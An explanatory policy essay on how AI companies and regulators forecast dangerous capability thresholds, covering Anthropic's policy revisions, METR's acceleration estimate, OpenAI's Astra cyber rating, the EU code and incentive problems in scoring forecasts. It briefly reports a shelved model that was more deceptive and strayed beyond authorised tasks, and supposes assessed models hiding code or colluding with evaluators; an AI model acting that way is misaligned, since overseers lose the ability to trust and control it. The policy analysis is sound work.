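A 27-fold gain is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3). To triple the speed of that progress, researchers' labour would have to become more than three times as productive, because research also needs computing power for experiments, and AI doesn't provide more of it. Ajeya Cotra, who made Open Philanthropy's 2020 forecast and now works at METR, uses a simple model in which labour and computing power matter equally, so labour has to become 3² = 9 times as productive. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) gives a range of four to nine times for the initial speed-up and perhaps ten times to sustain it, since ideas get harder to find.

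By the same arithmetic, researchers who became five times as productive would make overall progress only about 1.6 times as fast. So AI could transform the work of a company's researchers long before the company had to declare anything. Version 3.0 could be read as setting a much lower threshold, because "compress two years of progress into one" could mean doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 ruled out that reading five weeks later.

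Version 3.4 then addressed the case where progress would have slowed to half its normal pace without AI, but AI keeps it at the normal pace. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, even though progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI. It wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace gives less reason to expect that. This definition is defensible, but it means a company can depend heavily on AI for its research without crossing the threshold.

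### Whether a company can bind itself

Critics argue that a company isn't bound by a commitment it can rewrite itself. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning. GovAI reports that some people lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them think the pause commitment was binding, and that some dispute Anthropic's account of how strong the commitment had been.

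Karnofsky replies that a promise can work even if it can be broken. He believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to trick into helping with weapons without something like the policy. The work needed help from many departments with other priorities, and a public goal backed by the company's leaders gave staff a reason to cooperate. He is less sure that the policy helped security, where it directed effort to a few measures against the theft of models, possibly leaving less for more basic defences. He thinks a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable, and that level 4 was not achievable.

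GovAI's two authors, writing for themselves, began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive. They still think dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also think a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, while a report defending a risky release would not. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports, and they point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

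But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the escape clause would have let it avoid doing so. Anthropic would have been tempted to invoke the clause by arguing that its models added little risk, even if the added risk was large. They prefer an honest statement of what a company will do to a promise it won't keep. This argument is persuasive about Anthropic's candour but less so about safety, because the company could have made stronger promises that it was able to keep. GovAI suggests, for example, committing to minimum spending on its safety goals or requiring board approval to release models above a certain level.

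### METR's estimate and the missing evidence

By August 2026, Anthropic was close enough to the new research threshold that the wording of its estimates mattered. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of that month's risk report with what METR disclosed about the private one. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor".

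In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models in use on 15 July were low, but disagreed with how Anthropic had described its distance from an early-warning line. Anthropic's public wording was "less than two". METR calculated 1.97 from the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was accurate for the central estimate, but readers could not have known how close to two it was.

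METR published its own estimate on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. The main public measurement combines many benchmarks into one scale:

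- Anthropic's models since October 2025: 1.9 times the earlier rate of progress, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8
- The same models under other reasonable choices of analysis: 1.1 to 2.9 times
- Models from all developers: 1.4 times

METR estimates that overall progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The gap between 1.9 and 1.4 might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

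These figures can't show whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold of exactly two, and most of the evidence that might have helped is secret. Under the terms of access described in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, though much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. The missing material includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that METR's analysis of what might slow progress down is also missing.

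Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepted the redactions as a condition of it, but wanted Congress to demand the full report. The arrangement gave outsiders a rare independent conclusion based on a company's internal data, though they have to trust METR because they can't verify the conclusion themselves.

### Meeting a threshold on expected progress

Early in November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the research threshold. Cotra, who took no part in METR's assessment, thought after reading it that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Anthropic based its 10 November declaration on expected progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models", according to the filing that Zinner quotes.

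Counting expected progress lets a company act before slow measurements settle the matter. The American rule for failing banks, by contrast, relied on a late signal. But counting expected progress also makes Anthropic the judge of an unpublished forecast. The White House budget office had the same role under the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, though its forecasts, unlike Anthropic's, tended to avoid the trigger.

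One likely reason is that a finding of dramatic acceleration now has milder consequences for Anthropic. Under the 2025 policy, it would have implied a pause or slowdown until the company could protect its models against state-backed thieves. Under version 3.4, it leads to security research, closer monitoring of AI development inside the company, and reports with outside review. Karnofsky had predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest about risk once an unwelcome conclusion had less severe consequences, and the declaration fits his prediction. But METR had published its estimate five days earlier, and Anthropic made the declaration in a stock-market filing, so the company may have had other reasons for making it.

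Anthropic paused general releases of its models on 30 November, 20 days after the declaration, although crossing the threshold does not by itself require a pause. Since version 3.1, the policy has explicitly allowed Anthropic to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate.

### OpenAI's Critical rating and a model it shelved

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber capability if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every level of severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. The definition does not specify how many systems count as "many" or how well defended a target must be.

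On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for its upcoming model Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and set up monitoring of everything the model did as an agent, including during training and testing. OpenAI took these steps before it confirmed the rating on 1 September.

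Outside tests were less clear-cut at first. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a security company's trials using real software and hardware. Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, compared with 17% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any at the top level, "Elite". Someone could have cited the Elite results to dispute the Critical rating.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published stronger support on 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. This one was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. Both models took it over without help in every run they completed, and both did original security research in the process. GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168.

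AISI thinks the result supports the Critical rating for both models. It had switched off their safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. There were also no active defenders, and AISI has acknowledged that its ranges lacked penalties for setting off alarms. The result is therefore strong evidence about hardened networks that nobody is monitoring, but weaker evidence about networks with a security team on duty, such as a bank's. If OpenAI had waited for this result, it would have introduced the stricter controls almost four months later.

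OpenAI also held back a model for reasons unrelated to a capability threshold. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead. Alignment tests concern how a model tends to behave rather than what it is able to do, so a policy based only on capabilities would not have stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

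### Delay or precaution?

Anthropic in May 2025 and OpenAI in August 2026 added safeguards early, even though their thresholds were vague. Each acted because it could not rule out that its model had reached the threshold, though it could not prove this either. Proof would have required a laboratory trial in Anthropic's case and a government test in OpenAI's. The safeguards were affordable in both cases, and both companies could continue developing their models.

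Anthropic behaved differently when crossing a threshold could have stopped its work. It concluded that the lower research threshold had not been crossed, on evidence that METR considered inadequate, and it removed the higher requirements before any model triggered them. More exact wording might not have helped. "Fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher" is fairly exact, but nobody had a good way to measure whether a model could do it. Companies can also rewrite exact thresholds. In its first policy, Anthropic treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for level 3, but in 2024 it decided that this ability did not justify those safeguards and made it only a reason for more testing.

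The harm from vagueness is easier to see outside the companies. When Anthropic activated level 3, other developers and governments learned that it could not rule out a danger, but not whether it thought the chance was 5% or 50%. A government might reasonably ignore a 5% chance of a limited danger but pass an emergency law over a 50% chance.

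## Rules that would make forecasts binding

A government can require a company to say whether it thinks the chance of a danger is 5% or 50%. The European Union has partly done this. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that AI companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, companies that make the most advanced models must tell officials when they expect those models to become more dangerous.

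### A duty to forecast, mostly in private

Companies that follow the *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, define "systemic risk tiers", measurable levels of danger based mainly on what a model can do. Measure 1.1 requires them to estimate when they "reasonably foresee that they will have a model" above the "highest systemic risk tier already reached by any of their existing models". They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their reasons, assumptions and uncertainties.

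The measure sets no limit on how wide the range can be, so "between 2027 and 2040" might satisfy it. A template in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) would produce a more exact forecast, which an official could score. The company fills in the probability that it will pass its current highest tier within a certain number of months, and then its 10th, 50th and 90th percentile dates. One of METR's sample tiers is a model that succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours.

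*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act, but they can show that they comply in other ways. Signatories can withdraw at any time, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, so a company that came to dislike forecasting could leave the code.

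Signatories must give the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises them, an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five business days of approving it. The public gets at most a summary, from which the company can remove sensitive commercial information. OpenAI's summary, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but doesn't estimate when OpenAI's models will reach any of them. OpenAI may have given its estimates to the AI Office privately, so the omission doesn't show that it broke the code.

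Other signatories are vague in public too. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft tracks capabilities that it believes could emerge "over the short-to-medium term". In its June framework, xAI (2026) says the probabilities of particular loss-of-control scenarios are difficult to predict. That may be true, but the code calls for an easier forecast of when the company's models will pass the next tier.

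OpenAI's top cyber tier has almost the same wording as the Critical threshold that its model Astra met on 1 September. If OpenAI gave the AI Office a date in May, officials can now check how accurate the forecast was, but outsiders can't. Astra has reached the top of OpenAI's published scale, and the code requires at least one tier that a company's model has not yet reached. OpenAI would therefore have to define a fourth tier before it could make further forecasts about cyberattacks.

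Measure 4.2 of the code also requires a company to take protective measures before it proceeds if a model's risks will foreseeably "soon" become unacceptable. But the company makes the forecast and decides what counts as "soon" and "unacceptable", much as the White House budget office once decided whether its own forecast required spending cuts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concludes that company frameworks "have weak teeth" and sometimes lack quantitative thresholds.

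Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models by requesting information, demanding access to models or ordering recalls (the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains the timetable). Officials could use these powers to ask why a company's date had changed. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter doubted that the AI Office had the staff to follow such changes. In a statement published with the code, they warned that "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier" and recommended a foresight unit.

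### Pooling the companies' estimates

In March 2026, the signatories and the AI Office discussed how to produce these forecasts. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that they considered combining companies' estimates into an industry-wide view. Companies might be more candid if their estimates were anonymous, because rivals and journalists couldn't tell which company had given an alarming date.

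However, an average can hide the earliest date, which matters most. Suppose three companies expect to pass a tier in 6, 18 and 36 months. The average is 20 months, but a hospital that prepares for month 20 will be 14 months late for the first dangerous model. The pool would be more useful if it reported the chance that at least one company will have passed the tier by each date.

A company couldn't comply by submitting only a pooled figure, either. Measure 1.1 lets companies take joint estimates into account, but requires each one to estimate for its own models. A company that privately expected six months would mislead by reporting an industry average of 20. CADE's summary of the signatories' July meeting, *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), covers the monitoring of released models, copyright, and clauses that let a company respond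 to a less careful rival, but doesn't mention pooled forecasts.

### A forecast that triggers a pause

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), the economist Jason Abaluck proposes that a government agency or its contractor, rather than the AI companies, produce the forecasts. It would run a set of AI models as "evaluators" that could read, but not change, the code, training runs and research notes at every leading AI company. Each evaluator would independently estimate the chance of specified disasters within 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the company carried on as planned.

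If a headline figure based on these estimates rose above a set level, the company would have to pause development of its most advanced models during a safety audit. It could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed low enough for a fixed period. The swine flu programme of 1976 had no such rule for when to stop.

The disasters have to be defined as precisely as they would be in a betting contract. In Abaluck's example, the condition is that OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 before 1 June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. The event is a biological incident that kills at least a million people by 1 June 2029, with access to GPT-7 as a substantial cause.

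Abaluck wants forecasts because a test that confirms a dangerous capability may come too late, just as low capital was too late a warning sign at failing banks. But the evaluators would have to be good forecasters. In Abaluck's data from 2025 and 2026, the best AI models were about as accurate as the median public participant in a forecasting study and less accurate than superforecasters. Abaluck would therefore add forecasts from superforecasters until the models catch up.

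Evaluators would first have to show that they can accurately forecast events that happen often, such as model releases and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. This would test whether inside access makes forecasts more accurate. It would be weaker evidence that they can forecast disasters, because an evaluator could predict benchmark scores very well without knowing how many people would try to make a weapon.

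Companies might fear that the evaluators would expose their secrets, especially if a rival had built one of them. Abaluck would run the evaluators in sealed environments that release only the probabilities and a confidential explanation for the regulator. A company that deliberately hid information could face large fines, criminal charges or the loss of its permission to train models. The AI models under assessment might also hide code or collude with the evaluators. To counter this, Abaluck would use several evaluators of different origins and not tell companies which ones. He concedes that probably nothing can entirely prevent AI models from concealing information.

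Abaluck leaves open how high the trigger should be, except that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would demand immediate action. The AI Futures Project has suggested a monthly cap, which Gan (2026) analyses in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. In its example, outside assessors would ensure that no company ran an existential risk of more than 1% a month, or about 11% over a year. The cap would therefore let a single company run roughly the risk that Abaluck considers clearly unacceptable, although existential risk is a broader category than extinction. Neither figure is a final recommendation, but readers can compare the proposals because both use numbers.

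### Where the trigger belongs, and why a company would report less

Suppose delaying a model would cost its developer $2 billion and prevent a possible disaster that would do $100 billion of damage. The delay is worth its cost if the chance of disaster is above 2% ($2 billion ÷ $100 billion).

If the delay would prevent only half of the damage, the trigger should be 4%. To set the trigger, the regulator therefore needs an estimate of how much a delay would help, as well as a forecast of what will happen if the company carries on. Abaluck accepts this, but expects such estimates to depend heavily on the details of each intervention.

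Now suppose the company makes the forecast itself, and would pay for the delay but not the damage. It believes the chance is 3%. If it reports 1.9%, it avoids the delay and saves $2 billion.

A regulator might try to prevent this by fining the company in proportion to its Brier score, which honest forecasters can expect to keep as low as possible. If the true chance is 3%, the expected scores are:

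- Honest report of 3%: 0.03 × 0.97² + 0.97 × 0.03² = 0.029100
- False report of 1.9%: 0.03 × 0.981² + 0.97 × 0.019² = 0.029221

The lie worsens the expected score by only 0.000121, the square of the gap between 3% and 1.9%. For the lie to cost the company $2 billion in expected fines, the regulator would have to set the fine at about $16.5 trillion times the Brier score. Even an honest company would then expect a fine of about $480 billion, which is more than any company could pay and nearly five times the damage from the disaster.

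Larger lies are easier to deter:

| What the company believes | Worsening of expected score if it reports 1.9% | Fine per point of Brier score needed to deter the lie | Society's expected net loss if the company skips the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.000121 | $16.5 trillion | $1 billion |
| 10% | 0.006561 | $305 billion | $8 billion |
| 50% | 0.231361 | $8.6 billion | $48 billion |

Small lies do the least harm, but a company near the trigger can tell one with almost no penalty, and the regulator could not detect it from a single score.

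Punishing a proven lie would require a much smaller fine. If inspectors had a one-in-ten chance of finding an internal document that put the risk at 3%, a fine of more than $20 billion would remove the gain from reporting 1.9%. The company could respond by never writing the estimate down. But Abaluck's evaluators would read the underlying research and make their own estimate, so the company would have to hide the research itself.

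### Forecasts that prevent their own test

Suppose a rule requires a company to pause when an evaluator puts the chance of disaster at 2% or higher. If the evaluator forecasts 3%, the company pauses, and no disaster happens, the regulator can't tell whether the pause prevented a catastrophe or stopped a harmless project. The regulator would see what happens without a pause only after forecasts below 2%. If the evaluator gave a 1% chance on 100 occasions, the regulator should expect about one disaster, which is too little evidence to judge the evaluator's calibration well.

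Scoring these forecasts in the ordinary way would make matters worse by rewarding false alarms. Suppose that the true chance of disaster is 1% and that a pause would reduce it to zero. An evaluator that reports 1% has an expected Brier score of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 (lower is better). If it reports 2% instead, it triggers an unnecessary pause, no disaster follows, and it scores 0.02² = 0.0004. In this example, false alarms would improve the score whenever the true chance was between about 0.04% and 2%. A regulator that kept the evaluators with the best scores would therefore keep those that raised the most false alarms.

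The regulator could instead cancel the forecast if the company pauses, since the forecast only covered what would happen if the company continued. Economists and computer scientists have studied this approach in decision markets, where people bet on the outcome of each option, a decision-maker uses the prices to choose one, and bets on the rejected options are cancelled.

Suppose a government will adopt whichever of two safety plans has the higher estimated chance of working in a prediction market, and bets on the rejected plan are cancelled. Plan A trades at 30% and plan B at 90%. One trader knows that A's true chance is 80% and thinks B's price is right. If the trader honestly raises A to 80%, the government still chooses B and the trader earns nothing. If the trader also pushes B down to 70%, the government chooses A, the worse plan. The trader can then expect to profit from having corrected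 the price of A, and loses nothing on B.

In *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed that traders can have a reason to mislead a decision-maker who always takes the option with the best forecast. Yiling Chen and colleagues found a remedy in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (2011). The decision-maker has to give every option some chance of being chosen, however small, and increase the rewards on unlikely options in proportion. If the government had a 1% chance of choosing the less promising plan, bets on that plan would count 100 times as much if it chose that plan. Traders would then earn the most by forecasting honestly, at least if they aren't planning several trades ahead.

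A regulator could accept this randomness when choosing between a 60-day and a 90-day delay, but it could hardly let one company in a hundred go ahead despite a forecast of mass death just to give forecasters a reason to report honestly.

A safer approach is to respond to a capability forecast with safeguards that don't stop the capability from appearing. For example, people could still have scored a forecast of Astra's Critical rating after OpenAI took its early precautions. A halt to training would have prevented that, because the finished model might never have existed. Forecasts can therefore build up a track record if they trigger early, limited precautions rather than a full pause.

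### A speed limit that needs no report from the company

A regulator could also set a limit that works even if the company never reveals what it believes. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) observes that the people best placed to learn about a technology's harms often disagree with regulators about how far to develop it, and so have little reason to report their beliefs truthfully. It proposes combining a fixed tax on risky research with a hard limit on experiments.

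*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) extends the analysis to a technology that people learn about both by using it more widely and by waiting. Wider use may spread irreversible harm, and waiting delays the benefits. The paper proposes an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far a company can scale up its technology by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology, and revises the cap as it learns more. The company is free to scale up more slowly.

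Here is a simplified case with invented numbers. Releasing a model widely would bring society benefits worth 10 if the model is safe and harm worth 30 if it is not. The regulator thinks there is an 80% chance that it is safe:

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

Since the result is positive, the cap allows the release. At a 70% chance, the result would be −2, so bad news would lead the regulator to tighten the cap.

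The company knows more, because it has run private tests. Four times in five, such tests raise the chance that the model is safe to 95%, which makes release worth 8 to society. One time in five they lower it to 20%, which makes release worth −22. The average result for society depends on how the company reacts to bad news:

- It holds the model back: 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4
- It releases the model anyway: 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−22) = 2

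Even the reckless company leaves society with an average of 2, which is what the regulator expected from its own information. If the company is more careful, its private knowledge improves the result. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, in their model, no other rule offers a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the company learns in private.

Their rule is also the only one with this guarantee that is "time-consistent", meaning that the regulator never has a reason to replace it partway through. That would be valuable, given how often Congress and Europe's finance ministers set their own rules aside. But the regulator in the model wants only what is best for society, while those politicians also wanted to avoid unpopular cuts and fines.

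The guarantee depends on the company always being keener on the technology than society is. This is a reasonable assumption about a company that collects the profits and escapes some of the harm. However, the model has only one company, so it can't show what happens if a foreign rival ignores the cap. A speed limit removes the need for an honest forecast from the company, but the regulator still has to measure how far the technology has advanced and make its own forecast of the danger. Abaluck proposes using the evaluators' forecasts to set such limits.

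### What would set off the American proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares the three main proposals from members of the US Congress for regulating the most advanced AI, none of which had become law as of early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before they release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

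Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). One measure would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Anthropic (2026) had earlier called for mandatory tests for catastrophic risks, external evaluators and public disclosure of the results in its June policy framework.

The proposals differ in how much they depend on a forecast:

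| Proposal | What would set it off | Does it need a forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code, Measure 4.2 | Risk that will foreseeably soon become unacceptable | Yes, from the company |
| Abaluck's pause | Probability of disaster above a set level | Yes, from AI evaluators |
| AI Futures Project's cap | Existential risk above 1% a month | Yes, from outside assessors |
| MONITOR Act approval | A company wants to release an advanced model | No, but the decision may use one |
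| SAFE AI Act pace limits | The government decides to impose them | Not necessarily |
| Amodei's waiting period | A much stronger model is ready to help build the next | No |

A company can't avoid the MONITOR Act's approval process by lowering a probability from 3% to 1.9%, because the process starts with a planned release that everyone can see. But approval would come too late for dangers that arise before release, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei's waiting period would apply earlier, when a new model begins to help with research. A company might still avoid it by building several slightly stronger models in a row and arguing that none was "much stronger" than the last.

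Timing also matters for the SAFE AI Act, because most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would begin in mid-2028. The pace limits would come after the period when they were most needed if the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts for 2027 are right, but the delay would matter little if Ege Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation is closer.

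The length of a waiting period should depend on how quickly safety research makes models less dangerous. Gan works through a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, in which the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous to meet a risk cap of roughly 1% a month. Safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if the company puts all its computing power into safety, so a 90-day wait would allow time for only about one halving.

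The whole process would take at least 17.2 months. Gan allows 30 months for development, 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay, assuming a foreign rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Nobody has yet measured how productive safety research is, and if it is only half as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy could keep the danger below the cap and meet the deadline.

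## Arrangements that make forecasts welcome

A company that must pause whenever its forecast is high has a reason to report a low one. A government can instead try to make precise forecasts less costly to receive. The minister in the earlier example preferred a vague warning of a 20% danger (a score of −0.8) to a dated one (−1.0), because timely precautions earned 3 points and needless ones lost 2. If the precautions were cheap enough for a false alarm to cost only 1 point, the dated forecast would score better:

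0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2

Any false-alarm penalty below 1.75 points would make this minister ask for the date.

### Paying out on a flood forecast

Aid agencies usually appeal for money after a disaster. Lydia Poole of the Centre for Disaster Protection writes that such aid can be late, inadequate and influenced by politics. In 2020, the United Nations tried another method along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh, agreeing in advance which forecasts would release money, who would receive it and which fund would pay.

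The plan had two triggers. On 4 July, forecasters estimated a more than 50% chance of a severe flood in about ten days, so the World Food Programme (WFP) began phoning poor households to check their details. On 11 July, a five-day forecast showed the river reaching at least 0.85 metres above the official danger level, which committed the WFP to paying. From 14 July, it sent 23,434 households enough money for about two weeks' food. In the 2019 floods, similar aid had arrived 100 days after the peak.

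Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Early*, measured the effect. The WFP paid through a single mobile-money company, so households on the same lists without a working account there got nothing. The researchers compared 2,235 of these with 6,803 households that the WFP had selected for payment:

| Outcome | Without the cash | With the cash |
|---|---|---|
| Household took some action before the flood | 53% | 59% |
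| Children ate three meals the day before the survey, about three months later | 80% | 84% |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10, about three months later | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| An adult went a whole day without food during the flood | 29% | 11% |

The last row comes from a smaller survey in December, which relied on people's memories of July. The study was not randomised. Recipients were slightly better educated, and the researchers had no data on wealth before the flood. They compared early cash with no cash, so they could not show that early cash works better than the same sum paid later. An earlier version, *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (2021), reported that recipients borrowed more cheaply and gained slightly from getting the money a day sooner. In the 2026 version, the effect on borrowing is not statistically significant, and the benefit of an extra day disappears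 after a correction for testing several outcomes.

The WFP had good reason to want this forecast. The forecast released money without a new appeal, and the money would still have bought food for poor families if the flood had not come. The river forecasts were also very accurate, and neither the WFP nor the households could influence them. AI forecasts have neither advantage, but a government could still copy the scheme for spending that is useful even after a false alarm, such as replacing a hospital's oldest computers.

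### Forecasters outside the finance ministry

Frankel and Schreger found that budget forecasts were less biased in euro countries with independent forecasters. Britain moved its official forecasts from the Treasury, the finance ministry, to a new Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) in 2010. *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026), a report by Parliament's Treasury Committee, describes the OBR's legal protections. The OBR can demand any government information it reasonably needs, and it must publish a review of its own accuracy every year. Ministers cannot appoint or dismiss any of its three leaders without the committee's consent.

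Avoiding the OBR can raise a government's borrowing costs. In September 2022, Liz Truss's government announced large tax cuts without an OBR forecast. Investors sold British government bonds, borrowing costs jumped, and the government reversed most of the cuts within weeks. The cuts would have worried investors anyway, but the missing forecast made it harder to reassure them. *The OBR* (Curtice, Smith and Stone, 2026) cites research that budget rules monitored by an independent body lower a government's borrowing costs by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points. It applies this to Britain's whole debt and estimates a saving of £37 billion to £55 billion a year. That estimate doesn't separate the effect of the monitor from that of the rules, and countries that set up such bodies may already be more careful with money.

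Independence has not made the forecasts accurate. In March 2024, the OBR expected the government to borrow £87 billion in the following financial year, but it borrowed £152 billion. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) attributes the gap to persistent inflation, high interest rates and extra spending that a new government announced that autumn. The error was 2% of GDP, close to the 1.8% average that the IFS's *Chancellors’ responses to economic news* calculates for 40 years of official forecasts, most of them by the Treasury. According to Parallel Parliament, the government told Parliament that the OBR's borrowing forecasts had typically been more accurate than the Treasury's earlier ones.

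The Treasury knew about £10 billion of spending pressures that nobody reported to the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) before the March 2024 forecast (ICAEW's *Chart of the week OBR forecast evaluation*). A legal right to information is of limited use to a forecaster who doesn't know what to ask for. An outside forecaster of AI would have the same difficulty with a company's unreleased models.

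British politicians often blame the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) when its forecasts leave them less to spend. In *Don't shoot the messenger* (2026), the Treasury Committee's chair, Meg Hillier, complains that critics portray it as "a wielder of dark powers". Ministers can also weaken the OBR through its funding and appointments. It has to negotiate its budget with the Treasury, and when its head resigned in December 2025 over the early release of a report, the Treasury took more than six months to nominate a successor.

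Some criticism concerns the rules that use the forecasts. Davies (2026), in *headroom on the headroom*, argues that Britain bases its budget on a five-year forecast of a small gap between two large sums. He says the gap swings at random every six months, and governments wastefully start and stop investment projects in response. In *Oral evidence* (2026), Douglas Elmendorf, a former head of the US Congressional Budget Office, suggested a buffer, so that a target of £100 would become £100 plus or minus 5%. An AI rule that switched on when a forecast reached 20% and off when it fell to 19% would also react to small random changes, and a wider gap between the two levels would help.

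### Dutch parties that ask for a forecast

The Dutch government must use growth and unemployment forecasts from an independent planning bureau, the CPB, but makes its own budget forecast. A separate body, the Council of State, judges whether the budget follows the rules. Laura van Geest, a former head of the CPB, told the committee that this makes the bureau harder to blame for the budget than Britain's OBR is.

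Many Dutch political parties also volunteer for forecasts. Before elections, they ask the CPB to calculate the effects of their programmes, although the process takes months and requires detailed plans. Van Geest said a party can lose by doing this badly but hardly ever wins by doing it well. The benefit comes after the election, when participating parties find it easier to agree on a coalition. Only one party in the previous government had taken part, compared with most in the government formed in 2026, and van Geest said the later negotiations were easier. Two negotiations are weak evidence, since the parties and their disagreements also differed.

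The CPB still publishes bad news. In February 2026, days before the new government took office, it calculated that most people would have slightly less to spend under the coalition's plans (DutchNews, *New government's plans will reduce spending power*, 2026). But a government can avoid such calculations by keeping its plans vague. In 2024, the CPB and two other planning offices complained that many of the cabinet's measures were not concrete enough to calculate (NL Times, *Dutch government too focused on short term, planning offices warn*, 2024).

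At a recent election, the CPB tried replacing decimals with up or down arrows. Parties realised that an effect of 0.1 was enough for an upward arrow. AI companies could exploit broad risk categories in the same way, by adjusting a model until it fell just inside a lower category.

### Judging the method or the result

Suppose a forecaster correctly gives five independent dangers a 20% chance each. The chance that at least one of them happens is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). An employer who punishes forecasters whenever an "unlikely" event occurs will therefore probably punish even one whose probabilities are correct, and the remaining staff will learn to use vague words like "may" instead of giving probabilities.

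One remedy is to judge forecasters by how they reached their estimates. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on people who know they will have to explain their judgments. They think most carefully when they learn this before forming an opinion, and when their audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and method, and has not revealed its own view. People who know what the audience thinks tend to agree with it.

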